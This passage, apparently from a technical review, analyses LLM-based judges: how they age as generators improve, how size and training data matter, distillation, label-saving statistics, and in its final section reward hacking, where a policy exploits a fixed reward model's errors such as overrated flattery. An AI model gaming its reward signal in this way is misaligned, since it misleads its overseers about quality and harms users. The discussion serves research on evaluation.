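Five measures summarise such a table. Each is a difference between two accuracies, and the first four use only new questions. Below, $\text{Acc}_{\text{strong}}(J_{\text{weak}})$ is the old judge's accuracy on strong answers, and the other terms follow the same pattern.

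| Measure | Definition | For these judges |
|---|---|---|
| FutureProof | $\text{Acc}_{\text{strong}}(J_{\text{weak}}) - \text{Acc}_{\text{weak}}(J_{\text{weak}})$ | 53.26 − 56.72 = −3.46 |
| RefreshAdvantage | $\text{Acc}_{\text{strong}}(J_{\text{strong}}) - \text{Acc}_{\text{strong}}(J_{\text{weak}})$ | 60.86 − 53.26 = +7.60 |
| BackCompatibility | $\text{Acc}_{\text{weak}}(J_{\text{strong}}) - \text{Acc}_{\text{weak}}(J_{\text{weak}})$ | 58.82 − 56.72 = +2.10 |
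| CompatibilityShift | $\text{Acc}_{\text{weak}}(J_{\text{strong}}) - \text{Acc}_{\text{strong}}(J_{\text{strong}})$ | 58.82 − 60.86 = −2.04 |
| QuestionGen | Accuracy on new questions minus accuracy on training questions, with answers from the group the judge was trained on | Old judge: 56.72 − 61.39 = −4.67. New judge: 60.86 − 67.30 = −6.44 |

FutureProof measures how the old judge's performance changes as the answers improve. RefreshAdvantage is the gain from replacing the old judge with the new one when judging the improved answers, and BackCompatibility is the effect of the same replacement when judging answers from older models. CompatibilityShift measures how much worse the new judge does on old answers than on the kind it was trained on.

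### Results on mathematics

| Base model | Training | FutureProof | RefreshAdvantage | BackCompatibility | CompatibilityShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | SFT | −4.1 | +0.3 | −1.9 | +1.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | DPO | −5.5 | +7.0 | +0.2 | −1.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Both | −3.2 | +4.0 | −0.9 | −1.7 |
| Ministral-8B | SFT | −4.0 | +2.0 | −3.3 | −1.3 |
| Ministral-8B | DPO | −1.6 | +4.3 | +0.7 | −2.0 |
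| Ministral-8B | Both | −3.5 | +7.6 | +2.1 | −2.0 |
| Mistral-24B | SFT | −0.9 | +1.1 | −1.6 | −1.9 |
| Mistral-24B | DPO | −3.2 | +4.4 | −2.3 | −3.4 |
| Mistral-24B | Both | −6.2 | +5.9 | −2.9 | −2.6 |

Every old judge was less accurate on strong answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 points, and every new judge did better on them than the old one. The gains were small with SFT and larger when the training included DPO. The smallest differences could be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

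New judges lost little on old answers. The worst BackCompatibility was −3.3, and three of the nine values were positive. Singh and colleagues conclude that a new judge can replace an old one with minimal loss, which is fair for most of these judges. For Mistral-24B, though, all three replacements lost between 1.6 and 2.9 points, which could change the ranking of older models that are close in quality.

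The size of the judge made no consistent difference. With DPO alone, Ministral-8B gained 4.3 points, Mistral-24B 4.4 and Llama-3.1-8B 7.0. Singh and colleagues write that larger judges gain more from new data under DPO, and attribute the 7.6-point gain to Mistral-24B, but their accuracy table lists that gain for Ministral-8B with the combined loss.

The training method often mattered more than the age of the data. On strong answers, the old Mistral-24B judge trained with the combined loss scored 65.2%, while the new one trained with SFT scored 47.7%. The old judge also beat every new judge based on Ministral-8B, the best of which scored 60.9%. A developer who replaces an outdated but well-trained judge with a new one trained by a poorer method could therefore get less accurate judgments.

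### Are strong models' errors harder to spot?

A negative FutureProof value doesn't by itself show that a judge is out of date, because strong models may make subtler mistakes that any judge would be more likely to miss.

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a study from the same research group, found evidence of this. Fifteen general-purpose models, none trained specially for judging, checked individual answers to questions in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning. The same models had written the answers. When the model that wrote the answers was stronger, the checkers rejected a much smaller share of its wrong answers and accepted a slightly larger share of its right ones. The difficulty of the question mainly affected how often the checkers recognised a right answer.

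Filtering answers with a judge can even help a weak generator. When GPT-4o filtered the answers of a smaller and a larger Gemma 2 model, the accuracy gap between them shrank by 75.7%, because the smaller model's errors were easier to remove.

Singh and colleagues also tested their three base models before training them as judges. These models had not learned to judge from either group's answers, so they could not be out of date in the same sense. They still scored 3.0, 4.7 and 2.7 points lower on strong answers than on weak ones, an average loss of 3.5 points. The average loss for the nine old judges was almost the same, at 3.6 points.

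On average, training on weak answers raised accuracy by 19.4 points on weak answers and 19.3 on strong ones. Training on strong answers raised accuracy on strong answers by 23.3 points, so training on weak answers gave more than four fifths of that benefit. Most of what the judges learned therefore carried over, though Singh and colleagues write that their judges don't reliably generalise to stronger models.

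### What RefreshAdvantage can separate

RefreshAdvantage avoids the problem of subtler errors because both judges evaluate the same strong answers. Apart from chance, the average gain of 4.1 points must therefore come from the training data.

But strong answers might also be better training material in general, whatever the judge evaluates later. A simple model separates these effects. Suppose that

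- strong answers are $d$ points harder to judge than weak ones
- a judge loses $m$ points when the answers come from a different group than its training answers
- training on strong answers makes a judge $q$ points better on everything

If the old judge scores $a$ on weak answers, the four accuracies are

| Judge | Weak answers | Strong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Old | $a$ | $a - d - m$ |
| New | $a + q - m$ | $a + q - d$ |

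Subtracting gives

$$\text{FutureProof} = -(d+m), \qquad \text{RefreshAdvantage} = q+m, \qquad \text{BackCompatibility} = q-m$$

FutureProof combines difficulty with mismatch. RefreshAdvantage has no $d$ in it, but it does include $q$. Adding or subtracting the last two measures separates $q$ from $m$:

$$m = \frac{\text{RefreshAdvantage} - \text{BackCompatibility}}{2}, \qquad q = \frac{\text{RefreshAdvantage} + \text{BackCompatibility}}{2}$$

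For the nine mathematics judges, the average RefreshAdvantage is 4.1 and the average BackCompatibility is −1.1. These averages imply that mismatch between training and test answers lowers scores by about 2.6 points, while training on strong answers raises them by about 1.5 points regardless of the test set. The average FutureProof is −3.6, so mismatch accounts for about 2.6 points of that loss and difficulty for the remaining 1.0. On this estimate, most of the old judges' loss comes from outdated training data.

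The results for the untrained models suggest that difficulty plays a larger role, because those models lost 3.5 points and had no training as judges that could have become outdated. The model assumes that strong answers are equally hard for both judges, which may be wrong. A new judge may have learned to catch the subtle errors that strong models make, in which case some of the apparent mismatch comes from the old judge lacking that skill. A developer would retrain the judge either way, but if the old judge lacks the skill, training it on more answers in the new style would not help unless those answers also contained the subtler errors.

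### New questions

Unfamiliar questions lowered accuracy more than stronger generators did. Of the 18 QuestionGen values for mathematics, 17 were negative, with an average of −4.9. The new Mistral-24B judge trained with the combined loss had the largest drop, 10.2 points, from 81.3% on training questions to 71.1% on new ones.

For five of the six combinations of untrained model and answer group, accuracy on the two sets of questions differed by less than 0.7 points, so the new questions were not simply harder. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B on weak answers, where accuracy was 1.7 points lower on the new questions.

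The judges may have memorised answers. Every training pair includes a response with the right final answer, and the judges went through the mathematics data three times. A judge that has memorised 84 as the answer to a problem can choose the response ending in 84 without checking the steps. Memorisation would fit with the 24-billion-parameter judge's larger drops, since larger models usually memorise more. SFT-trained judges mostly had the smallest drops, but in most cases they had also learned less from training.

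Singh and colleagues conclude that training judges on the questions they are likely to evaluate can improve accuracy considerably. This helps with a fixed benchmark, but not with users' questions, which nobody knows in advance. A developer who tests a judge on its training questions will overestimate how well it handles users' questions.

The "new" questions also came from the same dataset as the training questions, so they were new only in that the judges had not trained on them. A change from mathematics to law would be a much harder test of how the judges handle domain shift.

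### Continued training

Retraining a judge from scratch for every new generation of models takes a lot of compute, so Singh and colleagues also gave old DPO-trained judges one further pass through the strong answers. This took about 1,000 training steps, compared with 2,800 for a new judge. The table shows percentage accuracy on new mathematics questions.

| Base model | Answers | Old judge | Old judge after further training | New judge |
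|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Strong | 33.9 | 37.2 | 40.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Weak | 39.4 | 40.1 | 39.6 |
| Ministral-8B | Strong | 54.9 | 54.8 | 59.2 |
| Ministral-8B | Weak | 56.4 | 55.3 | 57.2 |
| Mistral-24B | Strong | 65.4 | 66.1 | 69.7 |
| Mistral-24B | Weak | 68.6 | 66.8 | 66.3 |

Singh and colleagues present continued training as a balanced way to adapt to old and new answers, but the accuracies give little support for this. On strong answers, continued training improved Llama-3.1-8B by 3.3 points and Mistral-24B by only 0.7, and made no difference to Ministral-8B. All three remained 3.6 to 4.3 points behind the new judges. On weak answers, the updated judge was also worse than the new one for Ministral-8B, and beat it by about half a point for the other two base models.

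The difference in interpretation seems to come from how Singh and colleagues read one of their own figures. They report that RefreshAdvantage fell close to zero for the two Mistral-family judges, and take this to mean that training from scratch no longer had much advantage over continued training. But the plotted values (3.3, 0.0 and 0.7) are the gains of the updated judges over the old ones, so a value near zero means the update barely helped.

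FutureProof improved for all three judges. For Mistral-24B, it rose from −3.2 to −0.8, but most of that gain came from a 1.7-point drop in accuracy on weak answers. Because a judge can raise its FutureProof by becoming less accurate on the kind of answers it was trained on, the measure is hard to interpret without the accuracies behind it.

On strong answers to *training* questions, the further training raised every judge's accuracy by 2.5 to 3.3 points. The two Mistral-family judges therefore seem to have learned more about particular problems than about how strong models go wrong. More training steps or a mixture of old and new answers might work better. The table shows results with $\beta = 1.0$ in the DPO loss. Singh and colleagues also tried 0.1. With that value, the updated Llama-3.1-8B judge did slightly better on strong answers, but the other two did worse than before the update.

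### Smaller effects on MMLU-Pro

Singh and colleagues trained judges based on Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B on MMLU-Pro. The table compares these base models' average results across the three training methods with their averages on mathematics.

| | Mathematics | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Change from weak to strong answers, before training | −3.7 | −1.4 |
| FutureProof | −3.2 | −0.9 |
| RefreshAdvantage | +4.2 | +2.7 |
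| BackCompatibility | −1.2 | +0.7 |
| CompatibilityShift | −2.2 | −1.0 |
| QuestionGen | −5.2 | −2.8 |

All six FutureProof values were negative again, but the largest drop was only 1.8 points. Singh and colleagues suggest that changes in the generator matter less for knowledge questions than for problems that need long reasoning. The training set was also smaller, with 10,000 pairs for MMLU-Pro and 70,000 for mathematics. Less training data could explain why old and new judges differed less, but not why the untrained models also lost less on strong answers, so the subject probably explains at least part of the difference.

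In the simple model, the MMLU-Pro averages give a mismatch of about 1.0, an advantage of 1.7 from strong training answers, and no difference in difficulty. More than half of the gain from retraining would then come from strong models' answers being better training data, even for judging weak models, rather than from matching the judge to new generators.

### Stronger is not quite the same as newer

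Singh and colleagues sorted the generators by accuracy and treated the weaker models as older and the stronger ones as newer. The weak models appeared between June and October 2024, and the strong ones between September 2024 and March 2025. The periods overlap, and Qwen2.5-7B, a strong model, is a month older than Ministral-8B, a weak one. The simulated change from older to newer models covers less than a year.

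The gap between real model generations could be larger than the gap in this experiment. The strong models still got at least half of the mathematics problems wrong, so the experiment provides little evidence about judging models that rarely make mistakes. But companies that use trained judges might update them more than once per generation, so the mismatch could be smaller in practice.

No one seems to have published a direct replication with the models of 2026. The nearest parallel is in programming, where *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) describes a model trained by reinforcement learning to check program repairs. The table shows how many faulty programs the model rejected, by the source of the errors.

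| Source of the faulty programs | Rejected |
|---|---|
| Error types used in training | 91% |
| Error types left out of training | 84% |
| A generator left out of training | 79% |
| Real failed repairs by independent systems | 74% |

The checker accepted 78% of correct alternatives in the hardest condition, so it wasn't simply rejecting everything. But the rejection rate fell in the same order for every model in the comparison, which suggests that real failed repairs are harder to recognise than artificial errors. As with FutureProof, the drop from 91% to 74% can't all be due to unfamiliarity. There is no equivalent of RefreshAdvantage to separate the effect of unfamiliarity from that of difficulty, because that would need a second checker trained on the independent systems' repairs.

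Some evaluators may depend less on which model wrote the text. *AutoPyVerifier* (2026) learns short programs that check whether an answer meets a task's requirements. Checks learned from GPT-4.1's answers often worked on answers from other models, including the newer GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and raised F1 by up to 54.4 points. A program that tests whether a date has the right format gives the same result whichever model wrote the date. But some sets of checks transferred poorly, and for GPT-5.4 on one benchmark they brought no gain or a slight loss. The approach also requires that a program can test the task's requirements.

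### Questions without an answer key

Both datasets have a known final answer for every question, and Singh and colleagues labelled a response as right if its final answer matched, even if its reasoning was faulty. Essays and advice have no known answer to match, and people may also change their standards as the responses improve, as Shankar and colleagues observed.

*Hard2Verify* (2025) covers an intermediate case, open-ended problems from advanced mathematics, where people labelled each step of a solution as correct or incorrect. Three leading models checked their own solutions. On nearly every problem, the share of steps a model assessed accurately was higher than the share it had got right when writing the solution. The paper takes this as a hopeful sign that a judge can be weaker than the generator.

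The comparison sets a low bar, however. If 70% of a model's steps are correct, it can judge 70% of them correctly by approving every step without checking. Scoring higher means only that it rejected more incorrect steps than correct ones. The models were also checking their own work, so the test doesn't show how well an older judge would evaluate a newer generator's solutions.

The evidence is less encouraging for judgements of originality. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) tested language-model judges that compare the novelty of research ideas, using labels from peer reviews. When all the ideas came from people, one plausible change to the prompt could move a strong judge's accuracy by more than 20 points. Adding ideas written by language models to the comparisons made large shifts far more common and the judges less certain, and it could change which judge looked most robust. More reasoning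 and more expensive specialised judges helped little.

These judges were unstable even on familiar kinds of text, so outdated training is only one possible reason for their trouble with generated ideas. Retraining them would be harder than retraining a mathematics judge, because someone has to read each new research idea and decide whether it is original, while Singh and colleagues could label every new answer automatically by checking its final result.

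## What evaluator size and training data buy

When new labels are expensive, developers can try a larger evaluator instead. Most dedicated judges of 2023 and early 2024 were small. In the survey by Gao and colleagues, the typical fine-tuned judge had between 7 and 13 billion parameters, although one had a version with 66 billion. The training sets ranged from 1,317 to 300,000 examples. When a better base model appeared, developers could not easily transfer the old judge's training to it and had to fine-tune from scratch.

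Better base models appeared often. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested old judges and newer general models on pairs of responses with human preference labels. Outside two subsets in which the better response always came first, Auto-J, with 13 billion parameters, was right in 66.7% of cases. Qwen3-8B, a smaller general model from 2025 with no training as a judge, was right in 72.7%. Researchers can isolate the effect of size only by comparing models from the same family that had the same training.

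### A judge of scientific papers at several sizes

Tong, Li and colleagues made such a comparison in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026). Their judge reads the titles, abstracts and dates of two research papers and predicts which has more citations. Citations provide the labels without any annotators, which made it possible to train on 720,341 pairs of papers published up to 2024. Both papers in a pair come from the same field and period. The judge reasons in writing before it answers, and reinforcement learning rewards correct answers.

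The table shows consistent accuracy in percent. Random guessing scores 25%. The last column uses 904 pairs of papers from 2025, and the others use 1,000 pairs from the years covered by the training data.

| Base model | Before training | Trained on all fields | Trained on computer science only | Trained on all fields, 2025 papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion) | 5.3 | 61.9 | 55.2 | 66.3 |
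| Qwen2.5 (3 billion) | 28.0 | 72.8 | 68.2 | 65.9 |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | 50.2 | 76.6 | 72.2 | 68.8 |
| Qwen2.5 (14 billion) | 58.2 | 79.9 | 79.6 | 72.5 |
| Qwen2.5 (32 billion) | 63.5 | 81.5 | 81.8 | 73.9 |
| Qwen3 (4 billion) | 58.1 | 77.3 | 68.9 | 80.9 |
| Qwen3 (30 billion) | 69.7 | 82.7 | 76.4 | 83.1 |

Larger Qwen2.5 judges were more accurate, but the gains shrank as the models grew. Accuracy rose 10.9 points from 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, but only 1.6 points from 14 to 32 billion. Before training, the smallest model scored far below random guessing, probably because it usually picked the same position even when the two responses were swapped. Much of its improvement may therefore come from learning to answer consistently. The base model also mattered, since Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, reached only 57.9% after the same training, less than the smallest Qwen2.5 judge.

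Within the Qwen2.5 family, larger judges also seemed less affected by domain shift. Training on computer science alone lowered the smallest judge's score across all fields by 6.7 points and the 7-billion-parameter judge's by 4.4, but it made almost no difference at 14 and 32 billion parameters. The large Qwen3 judge was an exception, losing 6.3 points. It uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token, which may be why it behaved more like a small model.

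On papers from 2025, a newer base model helped more than a larger one. The Qwen3 judge with 4 billion parameters beat the older Qwen2.5 judge with 32 billion by 7 points, although it had been 4.2 points behind on the earlier papers. Before its training as a judge, it already led on the 2025 papers by 64.7% to 59.3%. Qwen3's pretraining data probably included more recent research, which would help it predict which topics were attracting attention. The data may also have included some of the test papers.

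The best judge scored 82.7%, against 81.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with reasoning. A gap that small could easily be chance on 1,000 pairs, and GPT-5.4 was 4 points ahead in computer science. Still, an open model trained on free labels roughly matched a leading commercial one on this task. Accuracy rose by about the same amount each time the number of training pairs doubled, although the models given more data also trained for longer.

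Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, because fashionable topics and famous authors also attract them. Tong and colleagues checked whether the judges relied on these cues by testing them on pairs of papers linked to the same academic and pairs on closely matched topics. Training still improved the two Qwen3 judges by 8.3 to 11.8 points on these pairs.

### Size, data and bias

Features unrelated to quality may still affect an accurate judge's verdicts. Zhou and colleagues gave the worse response in a pair an appealing but irrelevant feature, such as a confident tone or neat formatting, or told the judge that most people preferred it. They measured how many of a judge's correct verdicts became wrong.

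They trained Qwen2.5 judges with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on data that included misleading responses of this kind. Larger judges were more accurate on both the original and the altered pairs. Among judges that write their verdicts, larger ones were also harder to mislead. Reward models trained on the same kind of data were hard to mislead at every size, so extra parameters added little protection.

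At a fixed size, training data greatly affected how often reward models reversed their correct verdicts. A model with 7 billion parameters and ordinary preference data reversed 33.3% of them. When Zhou and colleagues added misleading responses to the data and kept the same loss function, the share fell to 14.4%. Two existing reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B were almost equally accurate on the original pairs, at 83.0% and 83.1%, but one reversed 11.4% of its correct verdicts and the other 23.3%. Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower figure to larger and better filtered training data.

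Adding more misleading examples did not always help. For a judge that writes its verdicts, Zhou and colleagues raised the ratio of misleading examples to ordinary pairs from 1:4 to 1:1. The share of reversed verdicts barely changed, from 10.8% to 11.9%, but accuracy on RMB, a general benchmark, fell from 60.7% to 53.2%.

### Distilling large judges into small ones

A developer who cannot afford to run a large judge on every text can have it label training data for a small one. Jawade and Wolfe (2026) tried this for translation in *TQLite*. They had OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 mark errors in machine translations, and kept about 99,000 examples on which the models' scores matched exactly. They then trained two versions of Gemma 3 to reproduce the marked errors. The table shows pairwise accuracy, in percent, on WMT data from 2022.

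| Evaluator | System level | Segment level |
|---|---|---|
| o3, high reasoning effort | 92.3 | 56.1 |
| Gemma 3 (12 billion), before training | 78.1 | 52.6 |
| Gemma 3 (12 billion), after training | 85.0 | 55.0 |
| Gemma 3 (4 billion), before training | 86.5 | 53.4 |
| Gemma 3 (4 billion), after training | 82.5 | 53.1 |
| COMET (2022) | 83.9 | 57.4 |
| MetricX, trained on ratings from 2020 | 85.0 | 58.8 |

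The larger student improved at both levels, and the smaller one got worse. This might mean that 4 billion parameters are too few for the task, but the starting figures are doubtful. In another of Jawade and Wolfe's tables, the untrained 4-billion-parameter model scores only 76.3% and 50.0% with what appears to be the same prompt, and compared with those scores the smaller student improved too.

With only about 0.6 billion parameters, COMET judged single translations better than either student or o3. It had learned from human ratings of similar translations, while the students had learned from models that were worse than COMET at this task. At WMT in 2026, however, the newest prompted judges were well ahead of COMET.

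Training the 12-billion-parameter student on 5,000 examples left its segment-level accuracy unchanged, and most of the improvement came after 10,000. CDRRM's rubric writer needed only about 1,000 examples.

Label quality also mattered. With 20,000 examples, the student scored 53.5% when the teachers agreed perfectly on all of them. It scored 51.2%, less than before training, when the set also included examples on which they disagreed widely. But filtering by agreement probably removes many difficult translations, which a judge most needs to learn from.

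### Strong generators as judges

Subramanian found that general leaderboards predicted how well decision models judge, so it seems sensible to use the strongest available generator as a judge. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports an apparent exception. In that study, 21 general models compared pairs of conversations about a document. One conversation in each pair contained a planted flaw, such as an answer that contradicted an earlier one. Each model had to identify the better conversation, the turn with the flaw and the type of flaw.

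Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic's flagship at the time, ranked 11th, below both the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemma 4, an open model with 31 billion parameters. Tang and colleagues conclude that skill at generating text does not directly translate into skill at judging it.

However, GPT-5.5, which came second, had written the conversations. When Opus 4.7 wrote them instead, Opus rose to third place and GPT-5.5 fell to seventh, while the order of the other 19 judges barely changed. Models seem to be better at finding flaws they planted themselves, so Opus's true rank is uncertain.

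Opus 4.7 may also have reasoned too little. It used an average of 549 tokens per pair, while the winner, Gemini 3.1 Pro, used 1,723. The older Opus 4.6, which had a fixed reasoning budget, did better than Opus 4.7. Tang and colleagues tried four new prompts for Opus 4.7, including one that asked for step-by-step reasoning, but none closed the gap. They call this a limit of capability, but Opus 4.6's result suggests that how a model allocates its reasoning also matters.

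### Accurate judges and useful training signals

Developers also use judges to train generators, and the most accurate judge may not produce the best generator. In *EVOLM*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2026) trained one 8-billion-parameter model both to answer questions and to write rubrics for the answers. A separate Qwen3 model, with fixed weights and no training as a judge, scored the answers by these rubrics.

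Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with judges of six sizes. They tested each judge on RewardBench 2, using the rubrics learned alongside it. Picking at random from four responses on this benchmark scores about 25%. They tested the trained generators on 12 benchmarks, including mathematics, programming and general knowledge.

| Judge size (parameters) | Judge's accuracy on RewardBench 2 (%) | Generator's average score (%) |
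|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 22.1 | 67.9 |
| 1.7 billion | 46.0 | 69.3 |
| 4 billion | 61.6 | 66.5 |
| 8 billion | 59.5 | 67.1 |
| 14 billion | 67.6 | 69.0 |
| 32 billion | 66.5 | 67.7 |

Larger judges were generally more accurate, but training with the 1.7-billion-parameter judge produced the best generator. Li and colleagues suggest that large judges can apply vague criteria, so the rubric writer has less need to be precise. After training, the writer's rubrics often include the expected answer to a mathematics problem, so a small judge only has to compare two numbers.

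The evidence that a small judge is better is weak. Across the six sizes, the judge's accuracy and the generator's score are almost uncorrelated (about −0.15). Two programming benchmarks account for more than two thirds of the gap between the best and worst generators, and Li and colleagues report only one result for each size. Even the smallest judge, which did no better than guessing on RewardBench 2, produced a generator within 1.4 points of the best. It is safer to conclude that accuracy on RewardBench 2 is a poor predictor of a judge's value in training. A reward model in the same study scored 86.4% on RewardBench 2 but produced a generator that averaged only 59.7%.

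### Correcting a judge's average with human labels

A weak judge can still reduce the cost of evaluation if people check a sample of its verdicts. Suppose that a chatbot has answered $N$ questions and the judge has given every answer a score $f$. People then give a score $h$ to a random sample of $n$ answers. A method called prediction-powered inference estimates the average human score for all the answers:

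$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i + \lambda\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i\right)$$

The first term is the average human score in the sample. The bracket compares the judge's average for all answers with its average for the sample. If the judge scores the sample lower than the rest, the sample probably contains unusually poor answers, and the formula raises the estimate. The weight $\lambda$ controls how large this adjustment is. For any fixed $\lambda$, the bracket averages zero over repeated random samples, so a bad judge does not bias the estimate.

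The best weight is the covariance of $h$ and $f$ divided by the variance of $f$. If $N$ is much larger than $n$, the variance of the estimate is then

$$\text{Var}(\hat{\mu}) \approx \frac{\sigma_h^2}{n}\left(1-r^2\right)$$

where $\sigma_h$ is the standard deviation of the human scores and $r$ is their correlation with the judge's scores. For the same precision, the judge therefore saves a share $r^2$ of the labels. ADEM's correlation of 0.44 would save 19%.

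Take an invented example in which the judge accepts 82% of 10,000 answers. People check 200 of them:

| | People accept | People reject |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 140 | 20 |
| Judge rejects | 10 | 30 |

In this sample, people accept 75% of the answers and the judge accepts 80%. The best weight is the share of judge-accepted answers that are right minus the share of judge-rejected answers that are right, 140/160 − 10/40 = 0.625. The estimate is 0.75 + 0.625 × (0.82 − 0.80) = 0.7625, or about 76%. The judge alone would give 82%, and more verdicts from the same judge would not correct the error.

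The squared correlation in the table is one third, so using the judge reduces the standard error from 3.1 percentage points to 2.5. This makes the 200 labels as informative as 300 without the judge.

### Why the saving is at most half

Suppose the chatbot improves while the judge stays the same. The judge still accepts 93% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, as in the example.

| Chatbot's accuracy | Judge's accuracy | Squared correlation | What 200 labels are worth |
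|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 85% | 0.33 | 300 labels |
| 90% | 90% | 0.24 | 264 labels |
| 95% | 92% | 0.16 | 238 labels |

The judge's accuracy rises because it has more right answers to accept, but it becomes less useful because more of the answers it rejects are right.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting its verdicts can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. Accuracy here means the share of correct verdicts for the judge and the share of correct answers for the model.

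The idea behind the limit is that the model's accuracy and the judge's accuracy both count the right answers that the judge accepts. The model's accuracy also counts the right answers that the judge rejects, and the judge's accuracy also counts the wrong answers that it rejects. If the judge's accuracy is no higher than the model's, the judge rejects at least as many right answers as wrong ones, so a rejected answer is at least as likely to be right as wrong.

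In the best possible case, the judge accepts only right answers, and exactly half of the answers it rejects are wrong. If $p$ is the model's accuracy, the judge rejects a share $2(1-p)$ of all answers. Only these remain uncertain, and each has a variance of ¼, so the remaining variance is $(1-p)/2$. Without the judge, the variance is $p(1-p)$. The ratio between the two is

$$\frac{(1-p)/2}{p(1-p)} = \frac{1}{2p}$$

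For a model with 90% accuracy, the best such judge reduces the number of labels needed to 56% of the original. This figure approaches 50% only as the model's accuracy approaches 100%. The judge in the example has the same 90% accuracy but reduces the number only to 76%, because it also accepts some wrong answers.

This argument assumes that human labels are correct, that people label a random sample, and that judge verdicts are free and unlimited. It also assumes that the judge does better than chance, because a judge that is nearly always wrong becomes a good one if its verdicts are reversed. It covers only yes-or-no verdicts, and a judge that also reports its confidence may provide more information. In Dorner, Nastl and Hardt's experiments, the actual savings were smaller than the limit.

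Numerical scores can save more than half if they correlate well enough with human scores. The 2026 WMT contest measured how well differences in evaluators' scores matched differences in human scores, which is close to what matters for comparing two translation systems. Squaring the correlations gives a rough idea of the labels each evaluator could save:

| Evaluator | Correlation | Approximate share of labels saved |
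|---|---|---|
| TransRubric | 0.744 | 55% |
| COMET (2022) | 0.610 | 37% |
| chrF | 0.601 | 36% |
| BERTScore | 0.496 | 25% |
| COMETKiwi (2022) | 0.426 | 18% |

COMET would save only slightly more annotation than chrF, which is untrained. The savings could be much smaller when the two systems being compared are both strong, because these correlations also include easy comparisons between good and bad systems.

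### A larger judge or newer labels

Size has helped most where the standard for a good answer stays the same. In Singh and colleagues' mathematics tests, a 24-billion-parameter judge trained on weak models' answers was more accurate on strong models' answers than any 8-billion-parameter judge trained on them. Proofs from old and new models must meet the same standard, so a more capable judge can make up for older training data. Where the standard changes, as with the topics that attract citations, recent knowledge can help more than an eightfold increase in parameters.

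New labels are also the only direct way to measure a judge's error on a new generator's answers. A developer could start by labelling a few hundred of them, which is enough to correct the judge's average score and estimate how many wrong answers it accepts. If it accepts too many, retraining may need only modestly more data, as it did for COMET on biomedical texts.

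## Training a generator against a fixed evaluator

In most of the cases so far, generators changed for reasons unrelated to the evaluator, but when a developer uses the evaluator's scores as a reward, those scores shape how the generator changes. Training makes the generator, now called the policy, more likely to write whatever the evaluator scores highly, including texts that it scores too highly. If a reward model slightly overrates flattery, a policy trained on it will probably flatter users more, while an unrelated new chatbot may or may not.

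Let $r$ be the true quality of a response, $\hat r$ the evaluator's score and $e=\hat r-r$ its error. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, call the difference between the two the proxy gap. In an idealised form of reinforcement learning, a policy that starts as $\pi_0$ ends as

$$\pi(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{b\hat r(x,y)} = \pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{b\,r(x,y)}\,e^{b\,e(x,y)}$$

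where $b$ sets how hard the training pushes. An error of one point therefore has the same effect as a real improvement of one point. Take two answers that are equally good and equally likely at the start, one of which the evaluator overrates by a point. With $b=1$ the overrated answer becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other, and with $b=5$ it becomes 148 times as likely.

When an evaluator's errors are only random, quality still rises with the score, but more slowly. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed, a text that scores $s$ points above the mean is, on average, only $r_c^2 s$ points better, where $r_c$ is the correlation between the evaluator's scores and true quality. With a correlation of 0.7, about half of any gain in score is a real gain in quality.

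Quality falls only if the evaluator's errors get worse as the policy moves away from the texts in the evaluator's training data. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023) reports that reward models became less accurate on unfamiliar prompts and responses. Their confidence was well calibrated for responses very unlike the training data, but too high for responses just outside it. A policy changes gradually during training, so it produces responses just outside the training data first.

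### The gold reward model experiment

Measuring this with people would take a huge number of ratings. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used 90% of these to train the proxies, smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

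They used two methods. In best-of-$n$ selection, the policy writes $n$ responses and the proxy picks one, so the policy's weights never change. In reinforcement learning, the weights change after every batch of responses. To measure how far either method had moved the policy, they used the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting policy:

$$\text{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right]$$

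For best-of-$n$ this equals $\log n-(n-1)/n$, which is 1.4 for 10 responses, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10.0 for 60,000.

The proxy's score kept rising with more optimisation, but the gold score rose and then fell. With $d=\sqrt{\text{KL}}$, and the starting policy's gold score set to 0, two curves fitted the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha-\beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

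The values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and between proxies. Roughly, $\alpha$ is how much optimisation helps at first, and $\beta$ is how quickly that benefit wears off.

To find the peak for best-of-$n$, set the derivative of $\alpha d-\beta d^2$ to zero. This gives $\alpha-2\beta d=0$, so

$$d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R(d^*) = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

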